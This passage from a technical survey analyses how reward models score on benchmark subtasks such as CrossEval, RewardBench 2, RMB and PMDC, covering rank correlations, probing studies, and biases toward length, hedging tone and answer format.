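Allowing for pairs that share a prompt would divide each $z$ by roughly 1.2. Critic-RM-Rank's average lead over the standard model would remain significant under both assumptions. Its lead on coding and reasoning probably would too, but because it is the largest of seven gaps, it needs a stricter threshold of about 2.7, and the corrected $z$ is almost exactly 2.7 under the more favourable assumption. The lead on tool use and coding is doubtful, and none of the smaller subtask gains would count as evidence by itself. These calculations cover only the uncertainty from the choice of test pairs. A reward model trained again with a different random seed could score differently, and the published accuracies don't show by how much.

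### The weakest link in writing and in judging

The three combined subtasks are there because Zhong and colleagues found that language models have trouble combining skills. They had GPT-4o grade the responses of 17 models on all 14 CrossEval capabilities and put the average grades on a scale from 1 to 100. Of the 58 combined scores whose two component scores differed by more than 3 points, 38 were below both components, and the other 20 lay between them but closer to the weaker one. They call this pattern the "Law of the Weakest Link". Claude 3 Opus, for example, scored 61.8 on image recognition and 66.2 on reasoning, but only 53.8 on prompts that needed both.

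The pattern is milder but still present when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces GPT-4o as the grader. Of the 48 combinations that met the 3-point condition with this grader, 24 scored below both components, 18 scored closer to the weaker one and 6 scored closer to the stronger.

Zhong and colleagues also tried changing one skill at a time with a tailored system prompt. For Claude 3 Haiku, a prompt aimed at image recognition raised the image recognition score by 3.7 points and lowered reasoning, the stronger skill, by 1.4, while the combined score rose by 4.6. A prompt aimed at reasoning raised reasoning by 2.9 points but lowered image recognition by 1.0 and the combined score by 3.5. Across two models and several prompts, one component rose while the other fell in ten cases, and the combined score moved with the weaker component in nine of them. This is better evidence than the static comparison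 because the test prompts stay the same.

Scores in the static comparison may not be comparable across capabilities, a problem Zhong and colleagues partly acknowledge. Every capability has the same share of hard prompts, but those in one may still be harder than those in another. Two of their combinations allow a closer check because the prompts are Spanish translations of prompts from a single-capability set. After translation, average scores fell by only 1.6 points on the reasoning prompts, over all 17 models, and by 0.6 points on the image prompts, over the 12 models with results. The overall gap between single and combined capabilities was 7 points (65.7 against 58.7). Adding a second skill therefore lowers scores only slightly on average when the underlying problem stays the same. This still fits the idea that the weaker skill sets the limit, since most of these models were better at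 Spanish than at reasoning or image recognition. But it suggests that some of the larger drops elsewhere come from harder prompts.

The pattern may well be different when a model judges answers instead of writing them. To write a good answer to a prompt that combines coding and tool use, a model has to get both parts right, but to choose between two answers, it may only need to spot one decisive flaw. For example, if both answers use the tool properly and one has a bug, skill at judging code is enough. Answers to combined tasks can also fail in more ways, which could make the difference between them easier to see. But if one answer has better code and the other a better explanation, the reward model has to weigh the two, which could be harder than judging either alone.

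The following table shows where each scorer's combined accuracy falls relative to its accuracies on the two single capabilities.

| Scorer | Coding + reasoning | Tool use + reasoning | Tool use + coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Below both | Below both | Between |
| CLoud | Between | Below both | Between |
| Critic-RM-Summ | Between | Below both | Between |
| Critic-RM-Rank | Above both | Below both | Between |
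| 70B judge | Above both | Below both | Above both |
| 405B judge | Above both | Between | Between |

The standard model comes closest to the weakest-link pattern, with lower accuracy on two of its three combinations than on either component. But the shortfalls are 2.5 and 0.7 points, both smaller than the standard error. The component accuracies also differ by less than 3 points in each case, so Zhong and colleagues would have excluded both combinations under the rule they used for policies.

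Of the 18 combined accuracies, 6 are below both components, 8 are between them and 4 are above both. If combining skills made no difference and every subtask were equally hard, we would expect 6 of each. The 3-point rule leaves 13 cases, with 4 below, 7 between and 2 above. Among the policies graded by GPT-4o, about two-thirds of the combined scores were below both components and none was above both. CrossEval therefore gives little support for a weakest-link effect in reward models, although the subtasks are too small to rule out a slight one.

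The combination of tool use and reasoning is the possible exception. Five of the six scorers were less accurate on it than on either component, and the 405B judge's accuracy was closer to its accuracy on the weaker component. These results are not independent, because all the scorers saw the same pairs, which may contain more near-ties or wrong labels than the pairs for other capabilities. Testing the scorers on new prompts that combine tool use and reasoning would show whether the combination is difficult or just this sample.

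### Do critiques help most on combined tasks?

The combined subtasks are not clearly harder than the single capabilities. The standard model averages 70.9% on the combined subtasks and 69.5% on the four single capabilities. Without English, the single-capability average is 72.9%, only 2 points above the combined average. Yu and colleagues nevertheless count tasks that need more than one ability among the harder benchmarks, where they say Critic-RM's improvements are more pronounced. They take this as a sign that critiques matter more in complex scenarios.

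Critic-RM-Rank's gains over the standard model look larger on combined capabilities than on single ones, but they are uneven. It gains 11.0 points on coding and reasoning, 6.9 on tool use and coding, and none on tool use and reasoning. The other critique-writing models don't show this pattern.

| Gain over the standard model, in points | Four single capabilities | Three combinations |
|---|---|---|
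| CLoud | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Critic-RM-Summ | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Critic-RM-Rank | 3.6 | 6.0 |

If critiques themselves helped most on combined tasks, CLoud and Critic-RM-Summ should also benefit more on those tasks. For Critic-RM-Rank, the two columns differ by 2.4 points, with a standard error of about 2.6 even before correcting for shared prompts. Most of the difference comes from coding and reasoning alone.

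The 70B judge's scores suggest another explanation for that gain. Without any reward training, the judge scored 78.2% on coding and reasoning and 80.7% on tool use and coding. The standard reward model, trained from the same language model, scored 68.3% and 72.4%. Critic-RM-Rank scored 79.3% on both, close to the judge's scores. It may therefore have kept an existing ability to judge combined tasks rather than gained a new one, while the standard model may have lost that ability, or become unable to use it, when training reduced its output to a single number.

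The judge's lead may instead come from the format, because the judge compares two responses side by side while the reward models score one at a time. CLoud also writes critiques, yet it scored only 73.2% and 73.4% on these two subtasks, so writing an analysis is evidently not enough to close the gap. The quality of the critiques may matter, as Yu and colleagues argue.

Yu and colleagues also varied the prompt for writing critiques, using a code-checking prompt for subtasks that involve code, a mathematics prompt for reasoning, and a general helpfulness prompt for English and tool use. They don't name a prompt for tool use and reasoning, the one combination on which Critic-RM-Rank gained nothing. A poorly matched prompt could be the reason. The code-checking prompt can't fully explain the gains elsewhere, because Critic-RM-Rank gained only 2.5 points on coding alone.

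Testing a second group of reward models on the same pairs would help to separate these explanations. No later paper appears to have done this, so all the evidence about reward models on CrossEval comes from six scorers in a single model family from 2024. The accuracies are more useful for comparing types of scorer than for judging what current models can do.

### Why tool use scores high and English low

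Among single capabilities, the standard model is most accurate on tool use, which has no dedicated training dataset, and least accurate on English, even though general chat and helpfulness data make up much of the list of training sources. This is the opposite of what we would expect if training coverage determined accuracy.

Transfer could explain part of this. Training on helpfulness, mathematics and code might teach a reward model to notice missing information or faulty steps, which also occur in answers that use tools. But the 70B judge, with no reward training, scored 77.4% on tool use, slightly above the standard model's 75.2%, so tool use was already comparatively easy before reward training. On English, the standard model is 3.9 points above the judge, so the chat data may have helped a little, though the gap is within sampling error.

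The ability might instead come from the underlying language model. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared eight models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on solving mathematics problems and on judging solutions to them, and found a correlation of 0.83 between the two. Llama 3.1 supports web browsing and code execution, so its developers presumably trained it for tool use. However, a correlation across models of different sizes doesn't mean that each model judges best where it writes best. When Zhong and colleagues graded Llama 3.1 70B's own answers on CrossEval, it scored 68.8 in English, 65.5 in coding, 62.9 in reasoning and 47.0 in tool use. As a judge, its accuracies on the same four capabilities were 55.4%, 70.1%, 71.4% and 77.4%, which is the reverse order. The 405B model's order is also reversed.

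Differences between the pairs could explain this reversal. Where language models write poor answers, as in tool use, an obvious failure or a human-written response may determine which answer is preferred. Preferences between English responses are more likely to depend on taste. Four capabilities are too few to confirm this explanation, but it does not require reward models to be especially good at judging tool use.

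The tool-use prompts also resemble ordinary chat more than the name suggests. They cover recent facts, details too precise for a model to be expected to have memorised, practical instructions, local recommendations, and uploaded files. Examples include a request for the current top ten hockey players in the USA, with their statistics and awards, and a request for a summary of an attached file in 150 words or less. Helpfulness training data include many requests for lists and summaries, even if none involved a search tool, so a reward model trained on them can detect when a response lists seven players instead of ten. Tool use on CrossEval is therefore only partly a held-out subtask.

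High accuracy on CrossEval's tool-use pairs is weak evidence of how well a reward model would do on a test made of function calls, which is further from everyday chat. *ToolRM* (2025) describes such a test, with 2,983 items, in which the reward model has to tell correct calls from incorrect ones covering 20 types of error. The test is a revision of an earlier benchmark whose incorrect calls were too easy for strong reward models to spot.

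Zhong and colleagues correlated the ratings of four LLM judges with the human ratings, which provides another check on the difficulty of each subtask. The last column of the table shows the pairwise accuracy that Yu and colleagues measured for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Subtask | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.1 405B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | 405B pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.383 | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.498 | 64.4% |
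| Reasoning | 0.681 | 0.699 | 0.704 | 0.731 | 71.9% |
| Coding | 0.627 | 0.568 | 0.599 | 0.624 | 77.5% |
| Tool use | 0.587 | 0.609 | 0.683 | 0.629 | 80.2% |
| Coding + reasoning | 0.618 | 0.600 | 0.623 | 0.664 | 78.2% |
| Tool use + reasoning | 0.642 | 0.698 | 0.665 | 0.729 | 75.6% |
| Tool use + coding | 0.484 | 0.545 | 0.588 | 0.639 | 78.9% |

All six scorers do worst on the English subtask in the pairwise test, and all four correlations are also lowest there. The four judges come from three developers, so the low English accuracy is unlikely to be specific to Llama or to one set of training pairs.

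The correlations don't explain why tool use does so well. Llama 3.1 405B agreed with the raters most closely on reasoning, its second-worst subtask in pairwise accuracy. Across the seven subtasks, the rank correlation between its agreement with the raters and its pairwise accuracy is zero. Two differences between the measures could account for this. For the correlations, the judges saw two other responses to the same prompt with their human ratings, which raised GPT-4o's overall correlation from 0.578 to 0.697. A correlation over all the responses also reflects comparisons between prompts, which pairwise accuracy leaves out.

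Noisy English ratings alone are unlikely to explain the accuracy gap. Suppose the standard model judges English and tool use equally well, its mistakes are independent of the label errors, and 12% of the tool-use labels are wrong. Its true accuracy would then be 83%, compared with the measured 75.2% on tool use. For its measured accuracy on English to be 59.3%, 36% of the English labels would have to be wrong, which is not far from the 50% expected if labels were assigned at random. Part of the gap is probably because the English responses being compared are closer in quality, or because the model is worse at judging general writing.

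An accuracy of 59.3% looks ordinary beside results from other test sets. On a large set of human preferences, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports accuracies of 66.6% for Athene-RM-70B, 62.4% for an 8B Skywork model and 59.3% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which averages 92.0% on RewardBench. Similarly, the standard model of Yu and colleagues has 98.3% accuracy on RewardBench's chat pairs, but 65.1% on the Reddit pairs from SHP and 58.3% on QA Feedback, a set of preferences about answers to open-ended questions. English is hard for reward models when the labels reflect people's preferences between two reasonable answers, but it isn't exceptionally hard in general.

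The order of the domains can change with the test set and the reward model. *DualEval* (2026) compared a proprietary and a public reward model with human votes, leaving out ties as Yu and colleagues did. Both models were most accurate on mathematics, at 87.5% for the proprietary model and 70.8% for the public one. The proprietary model's accuracy was almost the same on coding (73.9%) and generic prompts (74.2%). The public model was least accurate on coding, at 57.3% compared with 59.6% on generic prompts, but with 195 coding pairs, this 2.3-point difference is well within sampling error. Someone choosing a reward model for coding would learn more by comparing models' accuracies on the same coding pairs than by checking whether each model is more accurate on coding than on English.

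## Whether strength in one subtask goes with strength in another

The CrossEval results cover only six scorers from one model family, too few to show whether reward models that judge one capability well also judge others well. Researchers have scored far more reward models on larger benchmarks, and readers can use the published tables to compare rankings across subtasks.

### How the larger benchmarks divide the skill

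RewardBench, from 2024, has 2,984 cases in four domains (chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning), according to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Each case is a single preference pair, with prompts and responses taken largely from existing test sets. The reasoning domain combines 447 mathematics cases and 984 code cases, according to *RM-OPD* (2026), so a model's reasoning score may not show that it is good at only one of them. RewardBench is still widely used, although scores on it are close to saturation, as *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes.

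RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts come from real, previously unreleased conversations with chatbots.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response wrong | Basis for the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | Agreement between two LLM judges |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program |
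| Mathematics | 183 | An incorrect answer | A majority vote of models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Complying or refusing when it should not | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | The altered prompt that produced it |
| Ties | 102 | Any wrong answer to a question with many right ones | A manual check |

In each of the first five domains, a model must pick one correct response over three wrong ones, so random guessing would score 25%. The Ties score instead combines two tests: whether every right answer outscores every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A model that scores "red" far above "green" as a colour of the rainbow can fail the second test. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, and Ties has fewer prompts than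 Focus, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt.

*RM-OPD* splits each one-in-four item into three separate pairs, so its RewardBench 2 scores can't be compared with the official ones.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) sorts real user prompts into 12 harmlessness scenarios and 37 helpfulness scenarios, with the helpfulness scenarios grouped into 12 tasks such as translation and summarisation. It uses responses from 14 language models. For each prompt, GPT-4 listed five features of a good response, then rated every response from 1 to 5 by how many it had. Two responses form a pair if their ratings differ, but by less than 2.5 points. On a sample of 200 pairs, human annotators agreed with GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time for helpfulness and 78.0% for harmlessness.

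RMB also has a best-of-N test, in which each item has one winner and two to five losers, and a reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above all the losers. With $k$ losers, a scalar model that scores at random passes with probability $1/(k+1)$, which is 33% for two losers and 17% for five. An LLM judge in RMB compares the winner with each loser separately. If it guesses each time, it passes with probability $1/2^k$, which is 25% for two losers and 3% for five. The judge has a lower chance level because its verdicts don't have to be consistent with one another. This may partly explain why generative scorers lost more accuracy than scalar ones when Zhou and colleagues moved from pairs to best-of-N (22 points against 16 on harmlessness).

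### Rank correlations on RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues list the scores of 21 leading models by domain. A rank correlation shows whether two domains put the models in a similar order. If $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s ranks in the two domains and there are $n$ models, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

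The correlation between mathematics and factuality is only 0.33 across all 21 models, but it is 0.72 across the 15 that Malik and colleagues do not mark as LLM judges. The LLM judges account for much of the mismatch. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, ranks second in mathematics and last in factuality. The table gives correlations for the 15 other models.

| | Instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties |
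|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Instructions | | 0.43 | −0.10 | 0.63 | −0.27 |
| Mathematics | | | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Safety | | | | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Focus | | | | | −0.53 |

The average correlation between domains is 0.19, so a high rank in one domain only weakly predicts a model's rank in another. With 15 independent models, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.52 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, and only three pairs of domains meet that threshold. Correcting for the 15 pairs tested raises it to about 0.71, which only the pair of mathematics and factuality exceeds.

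Sampling error weakens the correlations. A mathematics score of 70% from 183 prompts has a standard error of 3.4 points, while the standard deviation of the 15 models' mathematics scores is 5.0 points. Some of the differences in rank are therefore probably due to chance, and the underlying skills may be more strongly correlated than the table shows.

### How the choice of models changes the correlation

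The 21 models are in the table because their averages are high, and selecting models by their average lowers the correlations between the domain scores that make it up. Suppose four models score (80, 80), (80, 60), (60, 80) and (60, 60) in two domains. The correlation between the domains is zero. If a leaderboard leaves out the weakest model, the correlation among the other three is −0.5, because a model that is weak in one domain is included only if it is strong in the other.

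The RMB results show the same effect. Zhou and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.57 between helpfulness and harmlessness among ten leading models, and conclude that it is hard for a reward model to be good at both. Their ten include the model ranked thirteenth overall and omit the sixth. On the best-of-N scores, the correlation is −0.67 for the actual top ten and +0.55 for all 19 models in their results. A trade-off may still exist among strong models, since a refusal can be both harmless and unhelpful, but a negative correlation among models chosen for their high averages is weak evidence of one.

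Including very bad models can raise the correlation between benchmarks. Malik and colleagues compared benchmarks using 17 reward models they had trained, and found a correlation of 0.89 between RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences. Three of the 17 were deliberately poor, and the worst scored 6.1% on RewardBench 2. Without these three, the correlation was 0.46.

RMB's correlations between helpfulness tasks look much higher than those on RewardBench 2. Zhou and colleagues report 1.00 for brainstorming and chat and 0.75, the lowest, for code and translation, and they attribute the difference to how similar the tasks are. However, the best-of-N scores by task in their appendix look wrong. Every model's code score is identical to its overall helpfulness score, and most models' scores barely change from task to task, as if the columns held running averages. The pairwise accuracies in the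 same tables don't have this problem, and they give a correlation of about 0.78 for both pairs of tasks. On these figures, the more similar tasks are no more strongly correlated.

Correlations between the harmlessness scenarios vary more. The correlation is 0.89 between violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons, but only 0.28 between specialised advice (medical, legal or financial) and sexual content. A single safety score can therefore hide large differences between topics.

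### Why a correlation does not show transfer

Transfer means that training on one domain changes accuracy on another. Scores on two domains can be correlated across models without any transfer, because the models differ in many ways besides whether their training pairs covered mathematics.

One such difference is the base model. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on the same mix of preference pairs, starting from two versions of Qwen 2.5 7B. The reward model built on the version already tuned to follow instructions scored 4.8 points higher on factuality and 3.3 points higher on mathematics than the one built on the raw version. Both skills improved together, but because the preference pairs were the same, the gain came from what the language model had learned before reward training.

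The correlation of 0.72 between mathematics and factuality may have a similar cause. Four of the 15 models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which one team built on different base models. Three of these four are among the top six in both domains. Without the series, the correlation falls to 0.52, which is not statistically significant for the remaining 11 models.

Differences in training data can also create a correlation. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from five base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each of two preference collections, one from Tulu and one from Skywork. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five base models, using the best training run in each case.

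| Domain | Tulu pairs | Skywork pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 72.8% | 61.9% | −10.9 |
| Instructions | 36.1% | 37.1% | +1.0 |
| Mathematics | 63.2% | 63.0% | −0.2 |
| Safety | 81.9% | 88.7% | +6.8 |
| Focus | 73.7% | 89.0% | +15.3 |

Across these ten reward models, the rank correlation between factuality (spotting false answers) and focus (spotting off-topic ones) is −0.68. It is negative because one of the two training collections is better for factuality and the other for focus. Among the five models trained on Tulu pairs the correlation is 0, and among the five trained on Skywork pairs it is 0.6. Training on both collections together gave accuracies of 73 to 76% on factuality and 81 to 91% on focus, so the two skills are compatible.

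To measure transfer, researchers have to keep the base model fixed, add training pairs from one domain and see what happens in another.

### Which models lead in which subtask

Five different models lead the six domains in the results of Malik and colleagues, which date from 2025.

| Domain | Leader | Score | Score of the overall leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b | 87.2 | 84.6 |
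| Instructions | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.8 | 77.6 |
| Safety | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9 | 96.7 |
| Focus | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Ties | LMUnit-llama3.1-70b | 90.6 | 81.2 |

The lead in safety is only one prompt out of 450, which is negligible, but the lead in mathematics is about 22 prompts out of 183. For scoring mathematics in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a better choice than the model at the top of the overall ranking.

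The top model on RMB also varies by subtask. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best on helpfulness overall and GPT-4o on harmlessness. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B came first of 19 models on code pairs, with 86.9%, but fourteenth on chat pairs, with 71.1%. A more recent 32-billion-parameter model from *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) scores 0.743 overall on RMB, just above GPT-4o's 0.738.

A newer reward model can also score below an older one when the test changes. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can judge responses against an individual's preferences. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the overall leader on RewardBench 2, scores below the older internlm2-7b-reward in two of the three Personalized RewardBench domains, by 4.7 and 3.1 points. The best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scores below 76% in all three.

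### Testing models on the cases where they disagree

A fixed benchmark includes many response pairs that every good reward model ranks correctly, which don't help to tell the models apart. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looks for the pairs on which two models differ most. Its method, PMDC, needs labels only at the end.

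They first took 1,000 prompts from six existing test sets, including sets on school mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the prompts to make it less likely that the reward models had seen them. Language models drawn from a pool of 20 wrote five responses to each prompt, which gives ten possible pairs per prompt and 10,000 in all. Ten reward models scored every response.

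Reward models use different scales, so Luo and colleagues rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the whole set:

$$s' = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

For two reward models A and B and two responses $a_1$ and $a_2$ to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

$$D = \Big|\big[s'_A(a_1)-s'_A(a_2)\big]-\big[s'_B(a_1)-s'_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

If A scores the responses 0.9 and 0.2 while B scores them 0.3 and 0.6, the gaps are +0.7 and −0.3, so $D$ is 1.0. Luo and colleagues keep the ten response pairs with the largest $D$ for each of the 45 possible pairings of ten reward models, which makes 450 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 then picks the better response in each pair. A reward model wins if it agrees with Claude Sonnet 4's choice and its opponent doesn't. A Bradley–Terry model, the same formula that reward models use to turn score gaps into probabilities, converts the wins into a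 single ranking.

The ranking is very different from the one on RewardBench 2. Seven of the ten models also appear in Malik and colleagues' table.

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 average | PMDC rank out of 10 | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 10 | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4 | 7 | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7 | 2 | 74.8% |
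| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8 | 1 | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7 | 9 | 26.0% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9 | 4 | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1 | 6 | 44.1% |

Across seven reward models, the rank correlation between RewardBench 2 and PMDC is −0.32, and the best model on RewardBench 2 comes last on PMDC. Luo and colleagues conclude that fixed benchmarks may overestimate that model's robustness. RMB produces a third ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which ranks first on PMDC, is fourteenth of 19 on RMB, well below Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B.

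The agreement rates measure how often a model agrees with the judge when it and another model prefer different responses, not how accurate it is overall. Exactly one of the two models agrees with the judge in each case, so the rates of all ten models should average 50%, and they average 49.9%. A rate of 24.9% therefore means that the judge agreed with the other model in about three-quarters of the cases, not that the model is less accurate than a coin toss. Each model takes part in 90 of the 450 cases, which is at most 0.9% of the 10,000 pairs, so a model could disagree with the judge in all 90 and still be right on 99% of the pool.

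The published rates also don't fit the stated design, because no whole number of cases out of 90 comes to 24.9%. The rates may come from a larger set, such as the 4,500 cases that Luo and colleagues labelled for a later experiment. Even then, a model's cases would cover at most 9% of the pool.

The rescaling is a more serious problem. Suppose most of a model's scores lie between 0 and 10, but one strange response gets −90. The range of scores is then 100 instead of 10, so a gap of 5 points is rescaled to 0.05 instead of 0.5. When this model is compared with another that has no such outlier, $D$ depends almost entirely on the other model's gap, so the method selects the pairs where that gap is largest.

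This can make one of two equally accurate models look far worse. Suppose both are right on 70% of all pairs and on 95% of the pairs where their own score gap is largest, and their errors are independent. On the selected pairs, the opponent is right 95% of the time and the model with the outlier 70%. The opponent alone is right on $0.95 \times 0.30 = 28.5\%$ of the selected pairs, and the model with the outlier alone is right on $0.70 \times 0.05 = 3.5\%$. The opponent is therefore right on 89% of the pairs where the two disagree.

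Luo and colleagues didn't try another way of rescaling, so it's unclear how much of the ranking comes from this effect. Three of the bottom four models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. They may share a real weakness or a distribution of scores that the rescaling compresses. Oddly, a much smaller DeBERTa-based model from 2023 also ranks above two of them. Repeating the selection with each model's scores converted to ranks would help separate the two explanations, and the judge would only need to assess the newly selected pairs.

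The reliance on one judge is less worrying. On 200 of the selected pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.0% of the time, with GLM-4-Plus 96.0% of the time, and with the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. That is much higher than the 75 to 78% agreement between GPT-4 and people on RMB, which suggests that the better response in these pairs is usually clear. The errors that PMDC finds are therefore probably real, even if they are rare. The ranking was also stable over five runs with different prompts and responses, but every run used the same rescaling, which could still have biased the ranking.

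Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a reward model on 4,500 of their labelled cases and tested it on RewardBench 2. Its score rose by 7.1 points on Ties and 4.5 on mathematics, but fell by 5.4 on Focus and 1.6 on safety. They report an overall gain of 3.1 points, from 56.8% to 59.9%. But the six domain scores after fine-tuning average 58.0%, so the gain is only 1.2 points. They did not compare these results with fine-tuning on 4,500 randomly chosen cases, so it is unclear whether choosing the disputed ones helped.

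### What the internal representations contain

Subtask accuracy is based on a reward model's final scores. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) study the internal vector from which a scalar reward model computes its score. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers six dimensions: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each dimension, they train a small linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a human label from the frozen model's vector. If the probe can tell harmful responses from harmless ones, the vector contains information about harm. MRMBench's easy version has two labels per dimension, and its hard version has three.

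Wang and colleagues find that no reward model ranks high on all six dimensions. They suggest that the training data may favour some dimensions, or that current training methods don't balance them well. The best reward model on the easy version, GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, averages 79.6%, compared with 75.2% for a baseline reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The two differ most in harmlessness (90.9% against 80.4%).

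Several probes may have learned only to give the most common label, which weakens the evidence on whether strength in one subtask goes with strength in another. Five of the 16 models score exactly 90.9% on complexity, and none scores above 91.1%. This would happen if 90.9% of the test responses had the same label and the probes predicted it every time. Verbosity has the same pattern, with three models tied at the highest score of 82.2%. A model's rank on these dimensions is therefore probably a poor guide to what it represents. Harmlessness scores are more informative because they range from 54.5% to 90.9%.

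A probe also can't show whether the reward model uses the information the probe finds. Suppose the vector has two entries, correctness and length, and the final layer gives them weights of 0 and 1, respectively. A probe could read correctness perfectly, but the reward would depend only on length. A reward model can therefore do well on MRMBench's correctness dimension and still score wrong answers above correct ones.

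Wang and colleagues try to find out which dimensions matter for a particular score. They group the vectors of labelled responses into clusters and measure how close a new response's vector lies to the centre of each. When the request was for instructions on making a pipe bomb, the response's vector lay close to the harmlessness clusters. The response therefore resembles others that differ in harm, but harm may not have determined its score. A more direct test would remove the harm information from the vector and check whether the score changes.

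## Surface features that can pass for skill

A reward model can rank two answers correctly without checking what either one claims. If the better answer in a set of pairs is usually the longer one, a model that favours longer answers will do well on that set and appear to have the skill the subtask is meant to test.

Let $c$ be the share of pairs in a subtask where a surface cue, such as length, points to the chosen response. Suppose a reward model follows the cue on a share $w$ of the pairs, chosen at random, and judges the content of the rest with accuracy $a$. Its accuracy is then

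$$\mathrm{acc} = wc + (1-w)a$$

With $w = 0.4$ and $a = 0.65$, the model scores 71% on a subtask where the cue is right 80% of the time and 55% where it is right 40% of the time, even though it judges content equally well in both. Yu and colleagues don't report how often the longer response was the chosen one in each CrossEval subtask, so nobody can tell from their results how much a cue like this contributed.

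### Length, layout and tone

Across open preference datasets, the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs, according to earlier research cited in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Reward models trained on such data learn a strong link between length and score from this mild imbalance. One likely reason is that length is easy to detect and differs in almost every pair, whereas a particular arithmetic mistake may occur in only one. Layout offers similar cues. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures several such cues by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers.

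In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of answer length while holding correctness fixed. For each school mathematics problem in GSM8K, they collected an incorrect answer (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then had a language model pad the correct answer to about 477 words. A reward model that judges correctness should prefer the correct answer equally often in either version. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the short version but usually picked the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, did worse with the padded version. It is reasonable for a reward model to penalise 300 needless words, but it is an error if a wrong answer scores higher because it is shorter.

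Tone also has a large effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer without the hedge to the same answer with it.

Removing one cue can leave others in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length can make training favour confident wording or agreement with the user instead, and that penalising length everywhere can remove useful content. Long answers are often better because they include something that short ones leave out.

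### The format flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs

In RewardBench's mathematics subset, people wrote most of the chosen solutions and GPT-4 wrote the rejected ones. Yu and colleagues noticed that the rejected solutions ended with an "# Answer" heading, while the human-written ones marked their final answers in another format. A reward model could therefore get many of these pairs right by recognising the format, without following the mathematics.

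Yu and colleagues rewrote the rejected solutions to mark the final answer the same way the chosen ones did, then reran the test.

| Reward model | Original pairs | Same answer format | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 80.3% | 76.9% | −3.4 |
| Critic-RM-Summ | 83.7% | 83.0% | −0.7 |
| Critic-RM-Rank | 82.1% | 81.7% | −0.4 |

The standard model's drop is a net loss of about 15 of the 447 pairs. Because both tests use the same pairs, this is probably more than chance. It would be statistically significant unless the rewriting changed the model's verdict on more than 58 pairs in total. The two critique-writing variants lost only two or three pairs each.

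The flaw had also hidden most of the difference between the models. Critic-RM-Rank led the standard model by 1.8 points on the original pairs and by 4.8 after the change. The labels on the two Critic-RM rows may be swapped, because a fuller table in the same paper gives 83.7% to Critic-RM-Rank and 82.1% to Critic-RM-Summ. If so, Critic-RM-Rank's lead was even larger. Either way, neither variant's accuracy changed much.

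The corrected accuracies could still be too high. Yu and colleagues changed only the format of the final answer, but human and GPT-4 solutions may also differ in length, phrasing and number of steps. The result shows that the standard model used the answer format as a cue, but not how much it used other cues.

### RM-Bench: setting style against correctness

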